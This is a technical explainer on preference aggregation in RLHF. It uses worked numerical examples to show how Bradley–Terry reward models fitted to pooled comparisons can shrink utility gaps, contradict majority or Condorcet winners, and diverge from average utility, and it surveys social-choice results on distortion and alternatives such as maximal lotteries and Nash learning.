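The average gaps are equal, but in the fit Y's lead over Z is 2.6 times X's lead over Y. Everyone agrees about Y and Z, so the pooled log-odds of Y over Z are exactly 1, but the fitted gap is 0.86. Disagreement about X shrinks this gap because the pooled log-odds of X over Y and Y over Z don't sum to those of X over Z, and the KL projection spreads the mismatch over all three pairs.

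More disagreement makes the distortion worse. If half the people give X a utility of 5 and half give it −1, its average utility is still 2. But its fitted lead over Y falls to about 0.002, and slightly more disagreement would put Y first.

Differences in noise can have the same effect without any disagreement. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models an annotator's log-odds for a pair as the true reward difference multiplied by an attention level, plus a default tendency unrelated to quality, such as favouring a familiar format. If attention is equal for every pair and there are no defaults, the scores are only rescaled. If attention is lower for some pairs, the fitted gaps on those pairs shrink more. This could happen, for example, because checking a factual claim takes longer than noticing bad grammar.

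### Indifference, noise and conflict

A small fitted gap can therefore come from very different populations. The four populations in this table all choose option a 55.3% of the time. The last column shows the new fitted gap if everyone's utility for option a rises by 1.

| Population | Fitted gap | Fitted gap after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a utility gap of 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
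| Everyone has a utility gap of 2.1, but choices respond to utility only a tenth as strongly | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Half have a gap of 2.5 and half have a gap of −1.5 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 55.3% are certain to choose a and 44.7% are certain to choose b | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the first population, the choice between a and b hardly matters to anyone. In the second, it matters to everyone, but people struggle to see the difference. In the last two, nearly half the population will prefer the other option, whichever one the developer chooses. These cases call for different responses, such as giving annotators more time in the second and offering different users different answers in the third, but the developer can't tell from the gap of 0.21 which response is needed.

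*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* calls the first two cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". It argues that confusing them is dangerous in AI training, because a response with a subtle but serious flaw belongs to the second. It also proves that comparisons alone can't distinguish them. For any set of rewards and any attention levels, some set of default tendencies reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards that put each pair in the observed order will fit, given suitable attention levels.

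Conflict is just as hard to identify. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in the broad class of M-estimators, which includes maximum likelihood, can consistently estimate the variance of people's utility gaps from anonymous comparisons. Comparing more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because a population whose gaps follow the bridge distribution with φ = 0.5 produces exactly the same choice probabilities on every pair as a population that agrees completely and has gaps half as large.

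Liu and colleagues' study of AI judges shows how easily people can misread a small slope. Researchers often treat a judge's fitted sensitivity as a measure of its reliability. In one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B had the second-lowest sensitivity of 20 judges when the fit ignored position, but the fifteenth-highest when the fit accounted for it. A developer who dropped the three least sensitive judges based on the first fit would have removed Mixtral for apparent noise that was partly a consistent preference for one position.

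Shrinkage also makes the direction of a preference harder to establish. The number of comparisons needed to tell a small gap from zero is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared, so finding out which option leads in the third population takes about five times as many comparisons as it would if everyone had the average gap of 0.5.

### What smaller gaps do to a trained policy

When a developer trains a language model on the scores with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of a's probability to b's by

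e^((s(a) − s(b))/β).

Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1. A gap of 0.5, the average in the first example, would raise the probability of response a to 99.3%. The fitted gap of 0.21 raises it only to 89.5%, so disagreement keeps the policy closer to its reference.

Dividing every gap by the same factor has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by that factor. A developer who tunes β by looking at the trained model's behaviour may therefore correct for the shrinkage without knowing about it.

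Changing β cannot correct unequal shrinkage. Consider two prompts with an average gap of 0.5. On one, everyone has that gap, while on the other, half the people have a gap of 2.5 and half have a gap of −1.5. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.043 shifts the policy on the contested prompt as much as its average gap would have at β = 0.1. But on the other prompt, the same change raises the odds in favour of a from about 150 to 1 to more than 100,000 to 1. The same problem arises within a single prompt, as the table shows for the responses X, Y and Z from above, with β = 0.5 and equal probabilities in the reference policy.

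| Response | Policy trained on average utilities | Policy trained on fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X | 86.7% | 62.4% |
| Y | 11.7% | 31.9% |
| Z | 1.6% | 5.7% |

The average utilities make X 7.4 times as likely as Y, and Y 7.4 times as likely as Z. In the policy trained on fitted scores, lowering β to 0.168 would restore the first ratio but raise the second to 171.

A weaker push where people disagree may not be sensible caution, because it moves the policy back towards the reference, which may suit neither group. The push is also just as weak when annotators agree but find the difference hard to see. It can even be too strong when a minority has the most at stake. If 90% of people have a utility gap of +3 and 10% have a gap of −20, the fitted gap is larger than the average, so training favours a more strongly than the average utilities would. At β = 0.5, the fitted gap multiplies the odds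 of a over b by 36, compared with 4 for the average gap.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a small gap can still change behaviour a lot if the KL penalty is weak. At β = 0.01, the fitted gap of 0.21 makes the policy choose *a* almost every time, although 45% of the original answers favoured *b*.

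## Can the fitted ranking contradict the majority?

A Bradley–Terry model is fitted only to labels, meaning recorded answers, and its ranking can contradict either the majority of people or the majority of labels. Most people prefer a to b if more than half of them give a the higher utility. Most labels favour a if a wins more than half of the recorded comparisons between the two.

With two options, the fit always follows the labels, because the fitted gap equals the pooled log-odds. It can still go against most people. Suppose 60% of people have a utility gap of 1 in favour of A, and 40% have a gap of 3 in favour of B. The pooled probability of choosing A is

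0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.458,

so the fit puts B ahead by 0.17. People who prefer B almost always choose it, while people who prefer A choose B more than a quarter of the time. B leads whenever the minority's gap exceeds about 1.7. Even a 90% majority can lose this way. If its members have a gap of only 0.2 in favour of A and the other 10% are certain to choose B, A wins just 49.5% of the labels.

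Collecting more labels in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of 0.458. Asking the same people again can help if the developer counts only each person's more frequent answer. If each person answers three times, with independent noise each time, A's share rises to 49.6%. With five answers each, it reaches 52.6%. Real annotators may remember their earlier answers, and repeating the question would then reveal less.

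The majority of people and the majority of labels can also differ when nobody makes errors. If 40% of people prefer B and each answers twice as many comparisons as each of the others, B wins 57% of the labels. In the running example, everyone answers without error and equally often, so the two majorities agree, and the fit contradicts both.

### A Condorcet winner in second place

In that example, A beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but the limiting fit under equal sampling ranks B first.

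The reason is the lopsided comparison between B and C. A wins both of its contests by 60 to 40, while B loses to A by that margin but beats C by 100 to 0. Under equal sampling, the fit ranks options by their total wins, so A ranks above B exactly when

P(A over B) + P(A over C) > P(B over A) + P(B over C),

or equivalently

2 P(A over B) + P(A over C) > 1 + P(B over C).

If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, the left-hand side is 1.8. B therefore ranks first once more than 80% of people prefer it to C, even if A's majorities stay at 60%.

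The more options there are, the larger the majority that can lose. Suppose a share w of people rank A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. With m options, B has the higher Borda score whenever w is below (m − 1)/m. With ten options, A can come second even if 89% of people rank it first.

### Pairwise majority consistency

Suppose we can list the options so that each one beats every option below it in more than half of their comparisons. Pairwise majority consistency, as Noothigattu and colleagues define it, requires the fitted ranking to match that list. Their definition uses majorities of labels rather than of people, so a method that satisfies it could still contradict most people's preferences.

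The condition does not apply when majorities form a cycle. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, and under equal sampling the fit gives the options equal scores. In the running example, the majorities do form a ranking, A, B, C, and the fit contradicts it.

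Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can violate the condition when the function that turns score differences into probabilities is strictly increasing and differentiable and has a strictly concave logarithm. The logistic function and the normal cumulative distribution function both meet these requirements, so replacing one with the other wouldn't solve the problem.

In their counterexample, a beats b in three of five comparisons, a beats c in three of five, and b beats c in ten of eleven. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first, even though the majority prefers a to b. In the table, the number of times b beats c varies, while c keeps one win over b and a's score is fixed at zero.

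| Wins of b over c | Fitted score of b | Fitted score of c | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 | a, then b and c tied |
| 4 | 0 | −0.85 | a and b tied, then c |
| 10 | 0.32 | −1.26 | b, a, c |
| 20 | 0.55 | −1.61 | b, a, c |

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, say that this counterexample relies on comparing some pairs more often than others. Unequal sampling strengthens the reversal but isn't necessary for it. With the same percentages and equal sampling, 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 is still less than 1 + 10/11, so b scores 0.16 higher than a.

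Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how common such violations are by drawing the three majority percentages uniformly between 50% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry fit violated the majority order in 16.6% of cases. Under equal sampling, the exact probability is one in six. Half of these violations reverse the top two options, and the other half reverse the bottom two. Real preferences may not be spread uniformly, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often reward models contradict majorities.

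### A reversal without disagreement

The same reversal can occur when everyone has the same utilities and no majority is large. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds of each comparison are the reward difference times the attention people give that pair.

| Comparison | Reward difference | Attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
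| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

For any positive ε, the majority in each pair favours the option with the higher reward. If ε is small and people compare the pairs equally often, the least-squares approximation gives scores of 2ε/3 for A, 4ε/3 for B and −2ε for C, so the fit ranks B first. With C's score set to zero, A scores 8ε/3 and B scores 10ε/3.

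The reversal occurs even at ε = 0.1, where only 52.5% of answers favour A over B, 52.5% favour A over C and 62.2% favour B over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reports that it also occurs at ε = 0.4. The exact fitted lead is then 0.12, about half of what the approximation predicts. The reversal ends at ε ≈ 0.63, when A wins about 65% of its comparisons with B. By then B already wins 96% of its comparisons with C, so it has little room to gain more.

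### What an unrestricted fit guarantees

An unrestricted fit can override a majority, but it satisfies some weaker conditions, including the Pareto condition. Suppose a beats b more often than b beats a and, against every other option, a has more wins and fewer losses than b. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a's fitted score is then at least as high as b's. If b had the higher score, swapping the two scores would raise the likelihood, so the original scores couldn't have been the best fit.

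A simpler condition, requiring a to score at least as high as b whenever a has won all of their comparisons, would be too strong. If a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once, it would force all three scores to be equal. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this by also comparing the two options' records against every other option. Their condition holds with high probability when everyone prefers a to b and annotators compare all pairs equally often in a large dataset, but the guarantee can still fail when rewards are linear.

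The second condition, monotonicity, requires that an extra win for a over b never lower a's score relative to any other option and never raise b's. The table above shows this for b and c. Noothigattu and colleagues describe monotonicity as an incentive to take part, since an answer can only move the two compared options in the direction the annotator chose. But it doesn't make honest answers the best strategy. Because of monotonicity, A's supporters in the running example can always lower B relative to A by claiming to prefer C to B.

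A Condorcet winner never comes last in a finite unrestricted fit. It wins more than half of its comparisons, whichever opponents it meets. Since fitted wins equal actual wins, the fit must give it a better than even chance against at least one of those opponents. By the same argument, an option that loses every majority comparison never comes first. Both results hold for any comparison design that includes the option.

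A Condorcet winner can come next to last in the fitted ranking. Suppose there are ten options, and 51% of people rank A first and C last, while 49% rank C ninth and A last. Both groups order the other eight options at random. A beats every other option by 51% to 49%, so its Borda score is 0.51. The other eight always beat C, which raises their Borda scores to about 0.55. When all pairs are sampled equally, the fit ranks options by Borda score, so A comes ninth.

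Merging datasets can also reverse a ranking that holds in each one. In one of the paper's examples, a beats c in six of ten comparisons in each of two datasets. In the first, c also beats b 100 times and loses once. In the second, b beats a 100 times and loses once. Fitting each dataset separately puts a ahead of c by 0.41. Fitting them together puts c ahead of a by 3.9, because the strong results for c over b and b over a outweigh the direct comparisons. This can't happen to a Bradley–Terry fit if each dataset compares every pair equally often, since the ranking then depends on total wins, which add up when the datasets are merged.

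### Should the fit follow the majority?

Noothigattu and colleagues regard these violations as a trade-off rather than as pathological, because the fit preserves a strong preference even if this overrides a weaker majority elsewhere. They accept that this may make such models unsuitable in some contexts. In the running example, the case for B is that nobody ranks it last.

Hollender and Kraiczy raise another doubt about majority consistency. Suppose a share p of voters judges responses by one set of feature weights and everyone else uses another. A linear reward that agrees with the majority on every possible comparison must use the first group's weights when p is above one-half and the second group's when p is below. A change in p from 51% to 49% would switch the reward completely from one group's weights to the other's. In many applications, developers might prefer weights in between.

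A lopsided comparison need not reflect a strong preference, which weakens the trade-off argument. When people choose without error, a 100 to 0 result shows that everyone prefers B to C, but not that anyone cares much about the difference. In the attention example, B's large win over C reflects how easily people notice the difference. And if the developer would never use C, B's win over it is weak grounds for overriding a direct majority for A, especially since sampling C less often can reverse the fitted ranking of A and B.

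### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model with a reward model, works well in practice if its reward model can contradict the majority. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1.

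Under this assumption, the fit provably satisfies pairwise majority consistency and puts any Condorcet winner first. An option that beats all the others has the most wins, so it gets the highest score, provided a ridge penalty keeps the scores finite. If the labels form a cycle, the theorem allows any order, and with three options all the scores are equal.

But the "majority" in this theorem is a single person's answer. Suppose a different random person labels each pair in the running example. The fit then has these possible results:

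| Labels | Probability | Fitted result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats both B and C | 36% | A first |
| B beats both A and C | 40% | B first |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 24% | three-way tie |

The fit matches its labels in the first two rows, but it is more likely to rank B first than to rank A first. If one person labels all three pairs instead, the fit reproduces that person's ranking, which puts A first with probability 60%.

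The theorem also assumes that each response to a prompt has its own free score. A reward model shares what it learns across many similar prompts, whose labels come from different people. If it averages their answers, it again learns pooled probabilities between 0 and 1, and a lopsided comparison can override a majority. The theorem is therefore limited evidence that deployed reward models follow most people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the majority largely incidental, a result of labelling costs, and recommend a different loss for developers who collect several labels per pair.

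### Taking a majority vote first

That loss counts only the majority's choice for each pair, which is the preprocessing that turns the fit into Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every voter gives a complete ranking, the unrestricted fit under this loss respects majority orders, Condorcet winners and unanimous preferences.

The guarantee requires enough labels to identify the majority. In the running example, a vote among three random people favours A over B with probability 64.8%, rising to 84.6% with 25 people. If a developer fits one model to many three-person votes, A's win rate against each of B and C is 0.648. This is below the 2/3 that A needs to come first, so B still ranks first. With five people per vote, A's win rate rises to 0.683 and A comes first.

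Even a vote among very many people doesn't help when most labels favor one option and most people prefer another. In the two-option example at the start of this section, B wins 54% of the labels, and preprocessing turns this into a 100% win. The developer would have to find out each person's own preference before taking the vote.

Preprocessing also discards the size of each majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. Xiao and colleagues object more generally that if 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, a model that always gives the first ignores the minority. They suggest that it might instead give the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim (2026) proposes a method with an adjustable trade-off between representing groups in proportion to their size and selecting the Condorcet winner.

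The majority-vote loss has a weaker guarantee when rewards are linear. Xiao and colleagues report that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can violate the other conditions. Ge and colleagues show that other ways of choosing a linear reward can respect both unanimous preferences and a majority order, if some linear reward can represent that order. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that their method also puts a Condorcet winner first, but this guarantee applies to the rewards after the method adds a separate adjustment for each response.

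### Changing the comparisons or dropping the scores

Changing which comparisons enter the fit doesn't generally make the fitted ranking agree with the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest dividing each difference between two responses' feature vectors by its length before calculating the loss, and reweighting the comparisons so that their directions are spread more evenly. Dividing by length doesn't correct an uneven spread of directions, and an even spread isn't enough if the lengths vary. Together, the two steps can preserve unanimous preferences but not majority ones.

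With two groups of different sizes, for example, the reward agrees with the larger group on every possible comparison only if its weights are proportional to that group's. Turning those weights slightly towards the smaller group's raises the larger group's loss very little, because that loss is already at its minimum with respect to direction, and lowers the smaller group's loss by more. The best fit therefore lies between the two groups, and its ranking matches the minority's on some comparisons.

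Another approach is to choose responses directly from the pairwise results, without fitting scores. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to responses so that no other way of choosing would beat the lottery more than half the time. When there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so the lottery in the running example always chooses A. In the three-way cycle, each option gets probability one-third. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models by training a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

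## Does the highest-scoring option have the highest average utility?

The highest-scoring option doesn't always have the highest average utility, and comparisons alone generally can't show whether it does. An option's average utility depends on how strongly people prefer it as well as on how many do. Ranking options by average utility requires a common unit for everyone's utilities, so that we can say a choice matters five times as much to one person as to another. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding 10 to all of one person's utilities raises every option's average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

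The Bradley–Terry model supplies a unit of utility, but a questionable one. A person whose utilities for two options differ by 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, so the model measures how strongly people prefer an option by how consistently they choose it. An annotator who reliably prefers one typeface to another has a larger utility gap than one who wavers between two medical answers. People who never make errors have infinite gaps on this scale, so finite utilities for them have to come from other evidence.

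### One dataset, two sets of utilities

In the running example, 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes errors. Many sets of utilities are consistent with these rankings. The table gives two examples, listing each group's utilities in the order A, B, C.

| Case | Utilities of the 60% | Utilities of the 40% | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
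|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B almost as good as A for the 60% | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| B much worse than A for the 60% | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The pooled choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so the limiting fit scores B 0.31 above A in both. B does have the higher average utility in the top row, but in the bottom row A's average utility is six times B's. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't distinguish the two populations, because they would keep producing the same pooled choice probabilities. The data do rule out C as the option with the highest average utility, since everyone prefers B to C.

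### When the two rankings agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fit ranks options by average utility. Each person's utility for an option is the option's average plus a personal deviation, which includes any momentary noise. Suppose the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, and that near-ties can occur. If a has a higher average than b, then a has a better than even chance of beating b, and is at least as likely as b to beat any other option. So a has the higher Borda score and, under equal sampling, the higher fitted score.

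This condition is hard to meet. In the top row of the table, the two groups' utilities differ by 1 for A but by 0.1 for B, so the deviations don't have the same distribution. Independence is also doubtful in practice, because someone who likes one long answer probably likes other long answers.

It isn't enough for the majority to prefer the option with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options:

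| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.60 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

The 10% whose utility for b is 1 are among those whose utility for a is 0. Majorities prefer a to b (60%), a to c (60%) and b to c (90%), so the majority ranking is a, b, c, the same as the ranking by average utility. But b has the highest Borda score, so the fit ranks it first. The bottom row of the previous table is another such case.

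### How Borda scores compress strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an identity that explains these failures. An option's percentile for a person is the share of the other options that the person likes less, with ties counting as half. Under equal sampling, the option's Borda score is the average of these percentiles over people, whereas its average utility is the average of people's utilities for it.

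A percentile has an upper limit, so if someone's favourite option becomes ten times better for them, its percentile doesn't change. If a person's utilities for the options follow a bell curve, moving an option from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84, but moving it from two standard deviations above the mean to three adds only about two points. If average utility is the goal, the Borda score therefore gives too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes.

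The compression doesn't change which option ranks highest if everyone's utilities are evenly spaced over the same range. In the running example, if the three options have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the 60% and 0, 1 and 0.5 for the 40%, their average utilities are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20, the same as their Borda scores.

Compression matters in their college-advice chatbot example. Suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the well-off 80% of customers and raises it by g units for each of the low-income 20%. Mentioning it raises average utility only if 0.2g > 0.8, or g > 4. If people choose without error, the fit scores answers that omit the grant log 4, or 1.39, higher, whether g is 2 or 200.

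### No method can recover average utility from pooled comparisons

Fitting the same data differently wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, a and b, and two equally common types of people. Option a has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, b has a utility of 3 for one type and −1 for the other, so b has the higher average. In another, b's utilities are 1 and −3, so a has the higher average. If people choose without error, each option is chosen half the time in both populations. Any method that returns one ranking for these data is therefore wrong about at least one of the populations.

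Noise in people's choices might seem to help, since a person with a stronger preference makes fewer mistakes. With enough answers from one identified person, it does. With pooled answers, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated average can still be as large as we like, even with only two people who both follow Bradley–Terry models. The pooled probability of choosing b over a is two-thirds in all three of these populations:

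| First person's gap in favour of b | Second person's gap in favour of b | Average gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6.91 | −0.69 | 3.11 | 0.69 |
| 13.82 | −0.69 | 6.56 | 0.69 |

Once the first person almost always chooses b, making their preference stronger barely changes the data.

In this table, the fitted gap has the same sign as the average gap. This is always true with two options and two equally common types who choose with logistic noise, because the type with the larger gap also has the more lopsided choices. When one type is more common, the sign can be wrong. Suppose 80% of people have a gap of 1 in favour of a and 20% have a gap of 10 in favour of b. The average gap is 1.2 in favour of b, but people choose a 58.5% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.34 in favour of a. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, for any continuous model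 of choice, no method can learn the ranking by average utility without some information about which annotator gave which answer.

The highest-scoring option may not have the highest average utility because the function that turns utility gaps into probabilities is curved. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if this function were a straight line. Each pooled probability would then be one-half plus a multiple of the average gap, and Borda scores would rank options by average utility. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so the fit ranks options by average utility more accurately when all the gaps are small and choices are therefore noisy.

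### A compromise that few people love

Shirali and colleagues illustrate a common way for the fit to miss the best average. Three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Prefers long | Prefers short | Slightly prefers medium | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but the fit ranks it first. Two of the three types prefer it to the short summary, and two prefer it to the long one. In each comparison, the two types that favour it do so by a utility gap of 1, while the third type favours the alternative by 3, but the answers barely reflect this difference in strength.

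With these utilities, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons, and its fitted lead is only 0.01. The result depends on how noisy the choices are. In the next table, we multiply every utility gap by the same factor before calculating the choice probabilities. This leaves the order of the average utilities unchanged.

| Multiplier on utility gaps | Medium's win rate | Medium's fitted lead |
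|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 50.3% | +0.01 |
| 3 | 63.5% | +0.55 |
| No errors | 66.7% | +0.69 |

When choices are noisy enough, the fit ranks the medium summary last, as average utility does. As people choose more reliably, the medium summary moves clearly into first place. More careful annotators would therefore make this fit a worse guide to average utility, even though each answer would better reflect that annotator's preference. Shirali and colleagues found a similar preference for a middling option in their estimates from the electric-vehicle survey.

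### How much average utility can a method lose?

In social choice theory, distortion measures the cost of working from comparisons instead of utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt it to language models. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses a over b with probability

σ(η (u(a) − u(b))).

The number η is the sharpness of choice. When η is 4.6, someone comparing the best possible option with the worst picks the best 99% of the time. For a given η, a method's distortion is the worst-case value of

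highest achievable average utility / average utility of the method's choice,

over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that the method always secures at least a third of what was achievable.

Without noise, the Borda count's distortion is unbounded. Suppose the 60% in the running example have utilities 1, ε and 0, and the 40% have 0, ε and ε/2. B still wins the Borda count with an average utility of ε, while A's average is 0.6, so the ratio of A's average to B's grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

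Noise puts a limit on the loss. As the utility gap rises from 0 to 1, the choice probability climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Its slope at zero is η/4, while its average slope over the whole range is σ(η) − ½. The ratio of the two measures the curvature:

R = (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below R if each person answers only one question. In their construction, a small minority gives one special option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The majority gives the special option 0 and every other option a small utility, such as 0.01. With η = 4.6 and a minority of 2.3%, every pooled probability is one-half, so the data are indistinguishable from coin flips, even though the special option's average utility is about 2.34 times that of the others. When there are many options, a method can find the special one only by luck.

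Maximal lotteries achieve this bound exactly. The proof uses the fact that, for utilities between 0 and 1 and with U for average utility,

P(a over b) − ½ ≤ (η/4) U(a) − (σ(η) − ½) U(b).

The inequality also holds when a is a lottery. A maximal lottery is preferred to the option with the highest average utility with probability at least 1/2, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging shows that the highest average utility is at most R times the lottery's average utility.

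The Borda count may choose an option that loses to the best option head to head, so the proof for Borda has to compare both with a typical opponent and use the inequality twice. This gives an upper bound of R². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves an upper bound of 2R for voters who submit full rankings, which corresponds to comparing all pairs equally often. This bound is tighter than R² when η exceeds about 3.8.

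| Sharpness η | Chance of picking the best possible option over the worst | Best possible distortion, R | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that, for large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η, so its worst case is roughly twice that of the best rule. Taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't improve the guarantee. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the resulting Copeland rule and show that its distortion also approaches η or more. Counting only first choices is much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially in η if there are enough options.

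These are worst cases over all populations, so they don't estimate the loss in a typical dataset. They also depend on where zero is on the utility scale. In the running example, A's average utility of 0.60 is six times B's average of 0.10. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would reduce the ratio to 1.45 without changing their choices or the absolute loss of 0.50.

### Why a KL constraint makes matters worse

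The bounds for Borda assume that the developer can choose any response. Under a KL penalty or constraint, the developer needs the scores to be accurate for the responses that the policy can produce, which may not include the top-scoring one.

Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses where this goes badly wrong. The table gives a version with η = 10.

| Response | Utility for 99.9% of people | Utility for 0.1% of people | Average utility | Chance of beating c |
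|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0999 | 0.06% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.10% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9990 | – |

Suppose c appears 2,000 times as often as a or b in the comparison data. The fitted scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c, which both rarely do. Response b beats c more often than a does because b has a few devoted supporters, so b gets a higher score than a, even though a beats b 73% of the time. Without a constraint, the highest-scoring option is still c, which also has the highest average utility.

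Suppose the reference policy produces a and b about equally often, and c so rarely that the constraint allows almost no probability on it. If the constraint allows the developer to move all the probability to either a or b, training on the fitted scores moves nearly all of it to b. Moving it to a would have given about 100 times the average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion grows at least exponentially with η, and that it has no upper limit if the design can favour particular pairs instead of drawing the two responses independently. Nash learning from human feedback, which applies maximal lotteries to policies, keeps its distortion at R or below under any such constraint, because its policy only has to be preferred at least half the time to each other policy that the constraint allows.

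The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. Developers often draw the compared responses from a model close to the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself.

### Is average utility the right goal?

In all of these results, a departure from average utility counts as an error, but a defender of the Borda count needn't accept that standard. In the summary example, the medium length gives everyone a utility of 1, while each of the other lengths gives one type a utility of 4 and two types a utility of 0. Many people would choose the medium length because everyone gets something from it.

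Shirali and colleagues give a formal argument for using average utility. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change that person's choice probabilities, so they require that it not change the overall ranking either. They prove that, under weak conditions, a rule that scores each option using only people's utilities for that option must then be a weighted sum of those utilities, which gives the average when the weights are equal.

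The requirement rules out maximising the utility of the worst-off person. That rule chooses the medium summary in the example. But if we add 10 to all the utilities of the types that prefer long and medium summaries, it chooses the short one, because the people who prefer short summaries are now the worst off. An egalitarian can reply that some people really are worse off than others, and that a developer should look for evidence of this outside the comparisons. The theorem doesn't exclude the Borda count, which meets the requirement but scores each option partly by people's utilities for the options it is compared with.

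A better argument for the Borda count is that it gives everyone the same influence, because each person has the same number of points to distribute, however strongly they feel. Under average utility, a small group with intense enough views outweighs everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who criticise the compression of strong preferences in the college example, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

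The Borda count is not reliably egalitarian, though. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the equal outcome. The Bradley–Terry fit would give the two responses the same score, because half the people prefer each. In the college example, where no compromise is available, the fit scores the well-off majority's choice above that of the students with the most at stake. And when a compromise does score highest, its lead depends on which other responses people happened to compare it with.

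So the fit doesn't guarantee high average utility or a good outcome for the worst-off, and whether its compromises are good depends on how strongly people hold their preferences, which the data don't record. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can be enough to identify the types in a population under suitable assumptions. A developer could then choose a goal and optimise for it. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average, but they regard the choice of goal as a social and policy question and say that policymakers might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population.

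Much of the conflict disappears when a developer can give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the simplest case, in which two equally common types of people prefer different responses, and each type values its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, but giving each type its favourite raises this to 1. Their method learns one policy that uses each person's known group memberships, which may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the ratio of the best single policy's average utility to the learned policy's was 1.08 on average, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. Shirali and colleagues caution that a single policy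 may still be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

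## What do real preference data show, and can the problem be detected?

Preference datasets record choices, not utilities, so researchers usually can't check a fitted ranking against the true average utilities. Instead, they have mixed labels on purpose, simulated annotators, looked for cycles in votes, and inferred utilities from surveys.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

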